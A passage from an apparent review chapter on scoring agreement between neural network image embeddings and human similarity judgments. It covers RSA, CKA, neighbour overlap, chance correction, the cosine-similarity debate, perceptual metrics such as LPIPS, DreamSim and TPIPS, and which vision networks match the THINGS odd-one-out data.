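The closest pairs count for little in a global score. Suppose a network agrees perfectly with people about 100 categories of 10 images each. Every image is closer to its own category than to any other, and the distance between images from different categories depends only on the two categories. Randomly shuffling the embeddings within each category doesn't change any distance between images from different categories, so the global score barely changes. But each image's nearest neighbor becomes a random member of its category, which is the right neighbor only one time in nine.

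Random triplets rarely detect this. After the first image is drawn, the chance that the second comes from the same category is 9/999, and the chance that the third does too is 8/998, so all three share a category in only 1 triplet in 13,847. In all other triplets, either the images come from three categories or two share a category and stay together regardless of the swap. Even if accuracy on the affected triplets falls from 100% to the chance level of 33.3%, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.005 percentage points.

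RSA does no better, because only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs formed by the 1,000 images, or 0.9%, lie inside a category. Those pairs occupy the top ranks before and after the swap, so none can move far in the ranking. The table gives the expected scores after the swap, starting from perfect agreement.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, random triplets | 100% | 99.995% |
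| Odd-one-out accuracy, triplets inside one category | 100% | 33.3% |
| 2AFC, both candidates from the reference's category | 100% | 50% |
| RSA, all images | 1 | above 0.999999 |
| RSA, separately inside each category | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 9 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that even a neighbor score can fail if *k* is too large. Each image shares its category with nine others, so a list of its nine nearest neighbors contains all of them, however they are arranged. CKA has no single value here because it depends on how spread out the categories are. In standard CKA, large differences between categories would usually hide the swap, but a version with a small enough σ would detect it.

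A nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because with nine or fewer neighbors, all of them come from the right category and the vote is unchanged. But someone viewing a neighbor-based explanation would see arbitrary pictures from that category instead of the ones most similar to the input.

In a real embedding, a swap inside a broad category would usually also change some comparisons with other categories. But THINGS leaves even more untested than the example does, because each of its triplets shows three different kinds of object. A network could reach the noise ceiling on THINGS while ordering the photographs of each kind of object at random. To evaluate a bird classifier's neighbors, researchers therefore need to report a separate score for trials that show only similar birds.

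### Agreement that arises by chance

Global and local scores also differ in the values they produce for unrelated embeddings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* while testing a claim that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. They compared networks with each other rather than with people, but the problem they found comes from the scores themselves.

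CKA between unrelated embeddings is above zero, and it rises with the length of the embeddings relative to the number of items. In the simplest case, where both embeddings consist of *d* independent random numbers for each of *n* items, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items and 1,024 numbers per item, that is about 0.5. The chance level for neighbor overlap with *k* neighbors is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on the length of the embeddings. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01.

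Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the items in one of the two embeddings, so that the numbers for a cat are paired with those for, say, a truck. They recalculate the score for many shuffles (200 in their synthetic tests) and find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the result is negative. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. This use of "calibrated" is separate from the calibration of probabilities described above. The procedure works with any score, including one that compares a network with people.

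Reporting only the best layer's score also inflates agreement, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of layers compared, even when the network's similarities are unrelated to human judgments. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the better of two layers for the networks trained to classify ImageNet images, but choosing between two layers over a very large number of triplets can't inflate the score much.

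Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA, a global score, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and his co-authors concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Some corrections instead make scores too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator of centered kernel alignment (CKA) can give arbitrarily low values for perfectly aligned representations when it has too few items and too few recorded neurons.

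You et al. object to describing the difference as local against global, because neighbor overlap covers close items and ignores distances, while CKA covers all items and uses numerical similarities. You et al. added a global score that ignores distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and measures how many links two embeddings share. After the correction for chance, this score also tended to rise with model capability. When the lengths of the shared links or the distances to the shared neighbors also had to match, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened for both scores.

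Their distinction is useful for neighbor-based explanations because viewers see which examples the system selected but usually don't see the distances. It also shows that a score can cover a whole dataset and still depend heavily on close pairs. In the example with 100 categories, 900 of a spanning tree's 999 links lie inside categories. The swap would replace about 80% of those 900 on average, so this global score would detect the swap, which RSA misses.

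### How far the scores disagree

If all measures of human-likeness captured one property, they would rank networks in roughly the same order. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, checked this for vision models, using up to 241 models and 50 metrics depending on which scores were available. Most of the scores came from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings and behavior. Their abstract reports an average correlation between metrics of only 0.198 across 80 models with complete results on 69 metrics. Some pairs of metrics were negatively correlated.

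Among the 42 models with all the relevant scores, a network's odd-one-out accuracy correlated more closely with how well it predicts activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioral measures, such as whether it misclassifies the same images as people. Ahlert and his co-authors note that the correlations vary widely, so the link with V1 may not hold in a larger sample. Another measure, which compares the parts of an image that people and networks rely on, did not correlate significantly with any of the others.

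These results don't isolate the effect of the scoring formula. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides a comparison into five parts: the items shown, the two systems, the measurements taken from them, the embeddings derived from those measurements, and the function that produces the score. The metrics Ahlert compared differ in most of these parts. A network could rank high on one metric and low on another because the images differ, or because one uses brain recordings and the other uses choices. The low correlations still show that a good score on one metric can't substitute for scores on the others.

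Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the averaging method. The two models with the highest overall Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th on the brain recordings. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new order had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original.

A more controlled comparison keeps the images and the networks the same and changes only the formula. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, applied four formulas to 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. They asked how clearly each formula separates pairs of models from the same family from pairs in different families. Their main statistic was

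d′ = (average within families − average between families) / √[(variance within + variance between) / 2]

so a *d′* of 2 means that the averages are about two standard deviations apart. RSA had the highest value, 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units in the two networks, had 3.59. Procrustes alignment, which rotates one embedding to fit the other, had 3.03, and linear predictivity, which allows any linear transformation, had 2.02.

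The pattern among the last three makes sense because a flexible transformation can remove real differences between two embeddings before the score is calculated. Kornblith and colleagues proved the extreme case, that a score which ignores every reversible linear transformation can't distinguish between embeddings that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. An embedding with 2,048 numbers for each of 144 images can easily meet that condition. A linear fit to human data on so few images would look perfect whatever the network had learned, unless the researchers tested it on other images.

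But separating families of networks is a different task from measuring agreement with people. Wu and his co-authors say they assumed that models in the same family should resemble each other, but networks from different families may have learned similar things. They also didn't test CKA or neighbor overlap. Their result is a reason to be careful with flexible transformations, but it doesn't show that RSA is the right score for evaluating neighbors.

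None of these formulas defines how high a score is high enough. For comparisons with brains, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the same score between two individuals as the baseline. This would also work for arrangements, where each person provides a full table. An RSA score of 0.4 between a network and a person is close to the baseline if two people reach 0.45, but far below it if they reach 0.9.

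### Cosines that training does not determine

All these scores depend on the network's similarities being meaningful. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that in some models they are not. They studied matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict which items a user will like. It gives every user and item an embedding and predicts a user's preference for an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

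If two films are at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and a user is at (2, 1), the user's predicted preferences for the films are the dot products, 7 and 5, and the films have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Dividing each film's first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 moves the films to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user to (6, 1). The predictions are still 7 and 5, but the cosine similarity is now 0. Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so training does not determine which cosine is right. Steck and his co-authors found a special case in which a permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Another common objective does give unique cosines, though they may not be the most useful ones.

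The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, as it does for CLIP, rescaling is ruled out because it would change the lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already affected their directions.

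Bouhsine's proof doesn't account for some special cases. For example, rescaling each dimension separately can move items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). This keeps their lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many items in varied positions, no such rescaling would keep all the lengths at 1, so the argument holds for most realistic data. It doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, which usually don't fix the length of their embeddings.

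In principle, a classifier's embeddings can also be rescaled without changing its output. For example, multiplying the first number in every bird's embedding by 10 and dividing its weight for each species by 10 would keep all the labels the same but could change the nearest neighbors. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that training doesn't rescale embeddings arbitrarily. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar main directions of variation, so the Euclidean distances between their items are similar too.

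Human judgments can also be used to test whether a network's cosines are meaningful. Steck and his co-authors used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity. For images, people's odd-one-out choices can serve as that measure, and arbitrary cosines would not be expected to predict them. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosines nearly always matched people's choices about as well as raw dot products did, or better. That supports using cosines for the networks they tested, although a different scaling of the same embedding might match people better.

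## Perceptual metrics trained on human choices: LPIPS and DreamSim

A perceptual metric is a computed image distance meant to match how different two images look to people. LPIPS, a widely used perceptual metric, learns how to scale an embedding's dimensions from people's choices, which is one way to make the embedding match human judgments better. A developer could use a perceptual metric to pick the training examples that appear beside a prediction.

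Older perceptual metrics work directly on pixels. Pixel error, the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels, understates the effect of blur, which changes an image's appearance a lot but its pixel values only slightly. SSIM, a formula from 2004, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, but it was not designed for distortions that shift or bend an image.

### From layers to a distance

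Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It takes its features from an existing network, such as AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Comparing two image patches takes five steps:

1. Run both patches through the network and keep the output of several layers (five for AlexNet). Each output is a grid with a list of numbers at every position, one number per channel.
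2. Scale the list at every position to length 1.
3. Subtract one patch's list from the other's at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, the distance between patches *x* and *x*₀ is

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ,ₕ𝓌 − ŷ₀,ₗ,ₕ𝓌)‖²

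where *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid in layer *l*, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled lists at one position, *w*ₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

If every weight is 1, each position contributes 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two feature vectors, so LPIPS ranks patches by cosine distance. Other weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose one position has two channels, the reference is at (0.6, 0.8), and two distorted versions are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96). With both weights at 1, their distances from the reference are 0.08 and 0.128, so the first version is closer. Setting the first channel's weight to 0 changes the distances to 0.04 and 0.026, so the second version is closer.

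LPIPS compares the two patches position by position and then averages the differences, whereas the bird classifier's embedding averages over positions before any comparison is made. Two photographs of the same tern, one with the bird on the left and one with the bird on the right, could therefore be close together in the classifier's embedding and far apart under LPIPS.

### What the human choices add

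Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from about 151,000 BAPPS trials, each judged by two people who chose between two distorted versions of a patch. A small extra network converts the two distances into a probability *p* that people choose the second version. The loss for the trial is

loss = −h ln(p) − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)

where *h* is the share of people who chose the second version. If the two people disagree, *h* is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when *p* is 0.5 too.

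Weights cannot go below zero during training, because a larger difference in any channel should never reduce the measured distance between two patches. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights ended at zero. Almost 80% did in the first layer and 28% in the last, so the metric relies mostly on later layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result on six sets of new trials. Two sets contain the kinds of distortion used in training. The other four contain the output of real software that enlarges images, colorizes them, deblurs video or adds frames to it. The table gives the average 2AFC scores, where guessing would score 50%.

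| Metric | Distortions as in training | Output of real software | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all weights 1 | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS: AlexNet, learned weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS: AlexNet, whole network adjusted | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| One person against another | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

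Most of the improvement over pixel error comes from the features AlexNet learned while training to classify photographs. These features add 5.7 points overall without using any human similarity judgments, and the weights learned from those judgments add only 0.9. The type of training hardly matters. Networks trained on tasks that need no labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, scored about as well as the classifiers.

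The last two columns also show a risk in fitting human choices too closely. Adjusting the whole network raised the score on familiar distortions by almost two points over the learned weights alone, but on the output of real software it lowered the score below that of AlexNet with no training on human choices.

A metric can score above the bottom row, for the reason given earlier about majority answers. A simulation in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) estimates the maximum at about 80%. BAPPS scores therefore have a narrow range, so a difference of one or two points is larger than it looks.

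Zhang and colleagues were concerned that people could decide which aspect of the patches to compare, so they checked the 2AFC scores against just-noticeable-difference trials, in which each question has a correct answer. Methods' scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.93. This makes it unlikely that the choices merely reflect the raters' strategies, at least for small distorted patches.

### DreamSim

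Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) developed DreamSim to compare whole images that differ in layout, pose and content. Its distance is simpler than that of LPIPS. Three networks each produce an embedding of the image, and DreamSim concatenates the three embeddings. The networks are DINO, which was trained on images without labels, and CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained to match images with their captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their concatenated embeddings.

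The human choices come from NIGHTS, in which each trial shows a reference and two other images that an image generator made from the same short prompt. Let *d*₀ and *d*₁ be the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and let *y* be 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − y(d₀ − d₁))

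Suppose people chose the second candidate. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.28, the order is right, but the gap is 0.02 instead of the required 0.05, so the loss is 0.03. If the second distance falls to 0.20, the gap exceeds 0.05 and the loss is zero. Training therefore pushes the preferred image closer only until the gap reaches a fixed margin, and it sets no target for how far apart two images should be.

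With 16,000 training trials, changing every parameter of such large networks worked less well than LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The added parameters came to about 0.67% of each network's size. The scores on the 2,120 test trials were as follows.

| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| Pixel error | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
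| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| The three networks joined, no human training | 90.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

Training on human choices helped DreamSim much more than it helped LPIPS, removing over half of the joined networks' remaining errors. Joining three networks mattered less. OpenCLIP alone reached 95.5% after the same training, while DreamSim averaged 95.9% over five training runs.

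The 96.2% covers only triplets on which raters agreed. Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and kept the 20,019 that had at least six votes, all unanimous. A perfect metric would score 100% on these, so the figure can't be compared with the 69.8% for LPIPS on BAPPS, where raters often disagreed. It also doesn't measure performance on the close calls that Fu and colleagues removed. Choosing among a photograph's nearest neighbors may involve many close calls, because a search through thousands of training images returns several that are about equally similar.

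### Distortions, and differences between images

LPIPS and DreamSim were trained on people's answers to almost the same question, but about very different images. In BAPPS, the dataset used for LPIPS, both candidates are distorted copies of one original, and the patches are only 64 pixels wide, which keeps people's attention on details such as noise and blur. In NIGHTS, the dataset used for DreamSim, the candidates are separate pictures of the same kind of thing and may differ in viewpoint, the number of objects or the main object's shape.

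To see what each metric had learned, Fu and colleagues compared the metrics' choices on 10,000 random triplets of everyday photographs with those of much simpler rules. A rule that picks the candidate with the most similar overall mix of colors matched LPIPS 65.3% of the time, DreamSim 58.4% and OpenCLIP 54.1%. A rule based on which objects appear and how much of the picture they fill matched DreamSim 58.7% of the time and LPIPS 53.8%.

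DreamSim depends less on color and more on objects than LPIPS does. But random guessing would match each rule 50% of the time, and no single rule explains much of either metric. DINO matched the object rule 58.3% of the time without training on the human choices in NIGHTS, so those choices can't account for much of DreamSim's sensitivity to objects. Training on them may have added some sensitivity to color, since DINO matched the color rule less often than DreamSim did.

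In another test, Fu and colleagues altered the images and counted how often DreamSim's choice changed. Replacing the foreground with random noise changed its choice more often than replacing the background did. Flipping the reference image horizontally had little effect. These results describe only DreamSim, and Fu and colleagues note that people may be sensitive to different things.

Fu and colleagues ran the most relevant test for neighbor-based explanations. They took 200 query images and found the ten nearest neighbors of each under five metrics. People saw a query with five candidates, one from each metric, and picked the most similar, so guessing would give each metric 20%. For a collection that includes sketches and cartoons, people chose DreamSim's candidate 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7%. For everyday photographs, they chose DreamSim's 33.6% of the time and DINO's 28.1%.

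People preferred DreamSim's neighbors more often than any other metric's, but they chose another metric's candidate about two times in three. They judged only resemblance and saw no predictions with the images. The result therefore supports using DreamSim to find convincing neighbors, but it doesn't show whether those neighbors would help anyone understand a classifier.

For the bird classifier, LPIPS would probably favor photographs with similar colors in similar places, such as terns against the same gray water. DreamSim would be more likely to return birds in a similar pose. Neither learned to distinguish Caspian Terns from Elegant Terns. The three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from one prompt naming one category, so no human choice in the training data depended on telling categories apart. Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS lowered agreement with the human choices in THINGS,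 which compare different kinds of object. They suggest that people making quick judgments attend to appearance more than to category. The design of NIGHTS could also explain the drop, because people can't use category to choose between two images from the same category.

### Better classifiers can be worse metrics

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that features from more accurate classifiers match human judgments better. Across networks of AlexNet's type, BAPPS scores correlated at 0.64 with performance on an image classification test. They concluded that features good for one purpose tend to be good for others.

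Kumar and colleagues found that the relationship between classification accuracy and agreement with human judgments reverses for stronger classifiers. They trained 722 networks on small ImageNet images and scored each on BAPPS with all channel weights set to 1. Scores rose with accuracy, peaked among networks that classified only 20% to 40% of the images correctly, and then fell. In a series of networks that differed mainly in depth, accuracy and agreement had a correlation of −0.84 beyond the peak.

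ResNet-6, which has very few layers, scored highest in that series at 69.1%. ResNet-200, a far deeper and more accurate network, scored 67.6%. Training ResNet-200 for a shorter time raised its score to 69.5% but greatly reduced its accuracy. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, showed the same pattern. ViT-B/8 scored 67.6% with standard training and up to 68.9% when Kumar and colleagues scaled it down.

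These differences are only about two points, but they appeared when Kumar and colleagues varied depth, width, training time or several other settings. They tried to find the cause, but it remains unknown. The accurate networks weren't consistently less sensitive to distortions, and their best single layer still did worse than the weaker networks' best layer. Reducing the number of ImageNet categories narrowed the gap without closing it.

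Comparing features position by position lowered scores but was not the cause either. Averaging features over positions before comparing them raised the score of a ResNet-6 with shortened training to 70.2%. This equals the score of the best version of LPIPS, which was trained directly on BAPPS, even though the ResNet-6 was not trained on any human similarity judgments.

BAPPS covers only low-level distortions, and newer networks do far better than LPIPS on NIGHTS. But even on NIGHTS, larger networks aren't reliably better. The largest versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP that Fu and colleagues tested scored slightly below the smaller ones, though MAE improved with size.

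A developer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one therefore can't assume that people will find the new classifier's nearest neighbors more similar. Using a separate perceptual metric to find the neighbors raises the earlier worry about persuasion, especially since some of the best metrics in Kumar's study came from networks that mislabeled most ImageNet images.

A metric can do well on BAPPS without any prior training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) presents LASI, which fits linear equations that predict each pixel from a dozen nearby ones and uses them to compare images. LASI uses no training images, labels or human judgments, yet the paper describes its BAPPS results as competitive with those of learned metrics. A good BAPPS score therefore doesn't show that a metric can recognize a bird, so a metric used to choose examples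 for a bird classifier needs to be tested on birds.

Metrics built on neural networks can also be fooled on purpose, a weakness that pixel error largely avoids. Someone who knows how the network works can change an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter its distances to other images, and perhaps its nearest neighbors. A metric that agrees with people on ordinary images may still disagree with them on images altered this way. Wang and colleagues list several attempts to make metrics more stable, including LipSim, which Ghazanfari and colleagues presented in 2024 as a provably robust metric.

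### Similar in what respect?

LPIPS and DreamSim each output a single distance for a pair of images, so their answers don't change with the aspect a viewer has in mind. If people looking at three images pick the first as the odd one out for pose and the second for lighting, each metric will get at least one of the two judgments wrong. On the aspect-by-aspect judgments that Wang and colleagues collected in 2026, LPIPS agreed with a randomly chosen rater 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The test put both metrics at a disadvantage because they can't take the named aspect into account.

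Wang and colleagues used their data to train TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) to measure similarity in a chosen aspect. They started from a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. The user supplies two images and a phrase such as "pose" or "background", and the model returns a similarity for that aspect. One version processes the images separately and takes the cosine of the two embeddings, so a system can store the embeddings and search them quickly. A slightly more accurate version processes both images together. Training converts the similarities to probabilities with the softmax described earlier and compares them with the raters' votes.

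The better version agreed with a random rater 64.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing system in the comparison. The 64.7% score is just below the human consensus of 67.5% but above the corrected figure of about 59% given earlier, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

TPIPS did less well on images unlike its training data. For the output of 17 image-editing and 3D programs, its agreement was 10.0 points below the human consensus, while the best existing system was 15.8 points below.

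Wang and colleagues used TPIPS to search 1.7 million photographs and retrieved different neighbors for the same query image depending on the aspect. To make the lists of neighbors more distinct, they subtracted 0.3 times the overall similarity from each score, so these examples overstate how well TPIPS separates the aspects without this adjustment. The separation is also imperfect. For a picture of two ducks and the aspect "number of objects", TPIPS scored other pairs of ducks higher than pairs of other things. TPIPS also takes much more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim, and a search needs a separate set of stored embeddings for every aspect.

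An explanation could use TPIPS to label its examples with phrases such as "similar in bill shape" or "similar in background", so the viewer wouldn't have to guess why two photographs count as similar. But the label would describe how TPIPS compared the images, and the classifier may have used something else. For the ibex that a classifier mistook for a parachute, a list of animals with similar horns would look sensible but hide the influence of the blue sky. A list of images with similar backgrounds would reveal that influence, but a developer would have to suspect the background first.

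### Fitting a metric to its users

People notice different aspects of images, so another response is to adapt the metric to them. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) attempt this with CLPIPS, their customized version of LPIPS. Twenty people each tried to reproduce ten target images by writing and revising prompts for an image generator. They made ten attempts per target and ranked them by similarity to the target. Trinh and colleagues turned the rankings into pairs in which one attempt was closer to the target than another. They retrained only the weights that LPIPS uses to combine its features, using a hinge loss like DreamSim's with a margin of 0.03.

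The Spearman correlation with people's rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524. The intraclass correlation, a stricter measure that also checks whether the metric and the person give each image the same rank, rose from 0.60 to 0.68, although the paper's discussion of limitations gives the final value as 0.55. The paper also describes the test inconsistently, referring to the training data in one sentence and the test sets in the next. Trinh and colleagues say they have not directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen images, so the gain may be smaller there.

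CLPIPS is a single metric fitted to all 20 people's rankings together, although the paper describes it as personalized. Trinh and colleagues did not try adapting it to each user, and they acknowledge that one model can capture only the average of users' preferences. They do show that LPIPS can be adapted to a particular task with a modest amount of data. Chong and colleagues provide stronger evidence for individual differences by fitting personal versions of DreamSim to eight people.

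The CLPIPS result suggests that a metric trained on one kind of comparison should be checked, and perhaps adjusted, on the comparisons its users will make when it is used to choose examples. If the metric were also fitted to each viewer, two people could see the same label from the same classifier with different neighbors, matched on color for someone who pays most attention to color and on shape for someone who looks at shape. Both might find these examples more convincing than those from a shared metric, even if the classifier had relied on neither color nor shape.

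## Which networks agree with people about objects

LPIPS and DreamSim learned from comparisons between versions of one image or between pictures of one kind of thing. When people judge the similarity of different kinds of object, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, they can also draw on what they know about the objects. Researchers have tested many networks on these judgments without first training them on human similarity data.

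The usual reference point is the 2022 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, who tested more than 70 existing networks on the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Most had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Some had learned from images without labels, and others, such as CLIP, from images with captions. One had learned from JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion labeled images.

The networks' scores ranged from about 37% to 54%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a ceiling of 67.22%. Their correlation with ImageNet accuracy was only 0.099. The triplet format doesn't explain this, because the correlation was 0.70 when Muttenthaler and his co-authors built artificial triplets with two images from one broad category and one from another. They also found no link between ImageNet accuracy and agreement on two sets of images that people had arranged on a screen.

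The table shows some of the networks. The last column gives the score after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of the embedding to human choices about other images.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| NASNet-L, ImageNet | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 77.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% |
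| ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet-21K | 83.8% | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, JFT-3B | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

### Size and training data

NASNet-L classifies ImageNet photographs far more accurately than AlexNet but agrees with people only about one percentage point more often. Among networks with the same training objective, architecture made little difference to agreement. The number of parameters didn't predict agreement either.

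Training data mattered more. Switching ViT-B/16 from ImageNet to a larger version with many more categories raised its score by over six points. ViT-G/14 did better still, but it is also a much larger network, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from size and how much from data. The networks trained on captioned images, using between 400 million and 6.6 billion of them, all scored about 60% to 61.5% after the transformation, so more data of the same kind doesn't seem to help indefinitely. EcoSet, another image collection, was designed to make networks more human-like, but networks trained on it agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet.

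A model's ranking can depend heavily on the transformation. CLIP scores almost four points below AlexNet without it and almost seven points above with it, probably because CLIP's embedding contains the features that people use but weights them differently. The finding that large, diverse datasets improve agreement is therefore clear only for transformed embeddings. A system that searches for neighbors in an untransformed embedding gets the lower score.

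Networks in a later study had a similar gap. In 2024, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a variety of networks to reproduce human-like similarities, which raised the networks' THINGS scores by 21% to 74% of their original values. If the ceiling of 66.67% limited the final scores, none of these networks could have started above about 55%.

### The training objective

The objective, the quantity that training optimizes, can change agreement without changing accuracy. In the 2022 comparison, several versions of ResNet-50 all classified about 77% to 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The version with the standard objective scored 50.9% on THINGS, and one that chose classes by cosine similarity scored 52.8%. A version trained with label smoothing, which sets the target confidence in the correct label slightly below 100%, scored only 45.8%.

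The training objective also mattered for networks that learned without labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learned to give two altered copies of a photograph similar embeddings and to push the embeddings of different photographs apart. They scored 47% to 48%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which trained without the second goal, scored about 42%, although they did better on ImageNet.

Changing an objective usually changes several things at once. Chang Ortega and colleagues instead varied a single number, α, while keeping the architecture and data fixed for each test. Leaving out a rescaling step, their networks maximized

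(1 − α) × log p(label | image) + α × log p(image)

The setting α controls what a network learns, from only classifying images at α = 0 to only learning which images are probable, as a generative model does, at α = 1. Chang Ortega and his co-authors trained networks at 11 settings of α and compared them with people on six tests. These included judgments of distorted patches in BAPPS, judgments of how glossy a surface looks, and a test of whether a network classifies by shape or texture.

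On all six tests, a mixture of the two objectives matched people best. But nine of the 11 settings are mixtures, so if noise alone determined the best setting, it would be a mixture on all six tests about 30% of the time. The best settings were often near the middle, which is stronger evidence that mixing helps.

None of the six tests compares different kinds of object, so a mixture might not do better on THINGS. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Linhardt and colleagues that image generators agree with people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers do.

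Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tested the idea that human similarity judgments reflect the need to learn new distinctions quickly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many components, to extract thousands of concepts from CLIP, such as "small animals" or "fabric items". Each concept defined a small learning task in which a second network received a sequence of images, predicted whether each one fit the hidden concept, and received the correct answer before the next prediction.

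This second network received each image as an embedding from an existing network, after a linear transformation that it learned along the way. Demircan and colleagues then kept only the transformation and tested the transformed embeddings. No human similarity judgments entered the training. They scored agreement with McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − (model's average loss) / (average loss from guessing)

For triplets, giving all three choices equal probability has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% on a triplet, even predicting those exact probabilities gives a loss of 0.90 and an R² of only 0.18, so a low R² can be close to the best possible score.

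The transformation improved agreement on THINGS for all four networks tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, a recent network trained without labels. On Levels, it improved agreement for all four networks on all three kinds of triplet, except that CLIP's gain was unclear for triplets within a single category. This exception matters for neighbor-based explanations, which depend on fine similarity.

Demircan and colleagues also trained a network on the same concepts without making it work out each one from examples. It usually agreed with people less, which suggests that learning to learn contributed to the gain. But the concepts came from CLIP, so networks trained on them may have picked up some of what CLIP learned from captions.

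### A few broad categories

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, by Mehta and Bonner (2026), reports that a network can agree better with people if it learns far fewer categories. Mehta and Bonner took an existing network's embeddings of all the ImageNet training images and found the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Splitting the images at the median along one direction gives two classes. Splitting them along three directions gives eight, because an image can be above or below the median on each. They trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes. A label for one of eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with almost 10 for one of ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories.

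Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with the 66-dimensional embedding fitted to people's THINGS choices. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes agreed with people considerably better than the same architecture trained on 1,000 classes. The networks trained on broad classes also had the highest agreement of all the models compared, which included CLIP and DINOv3.

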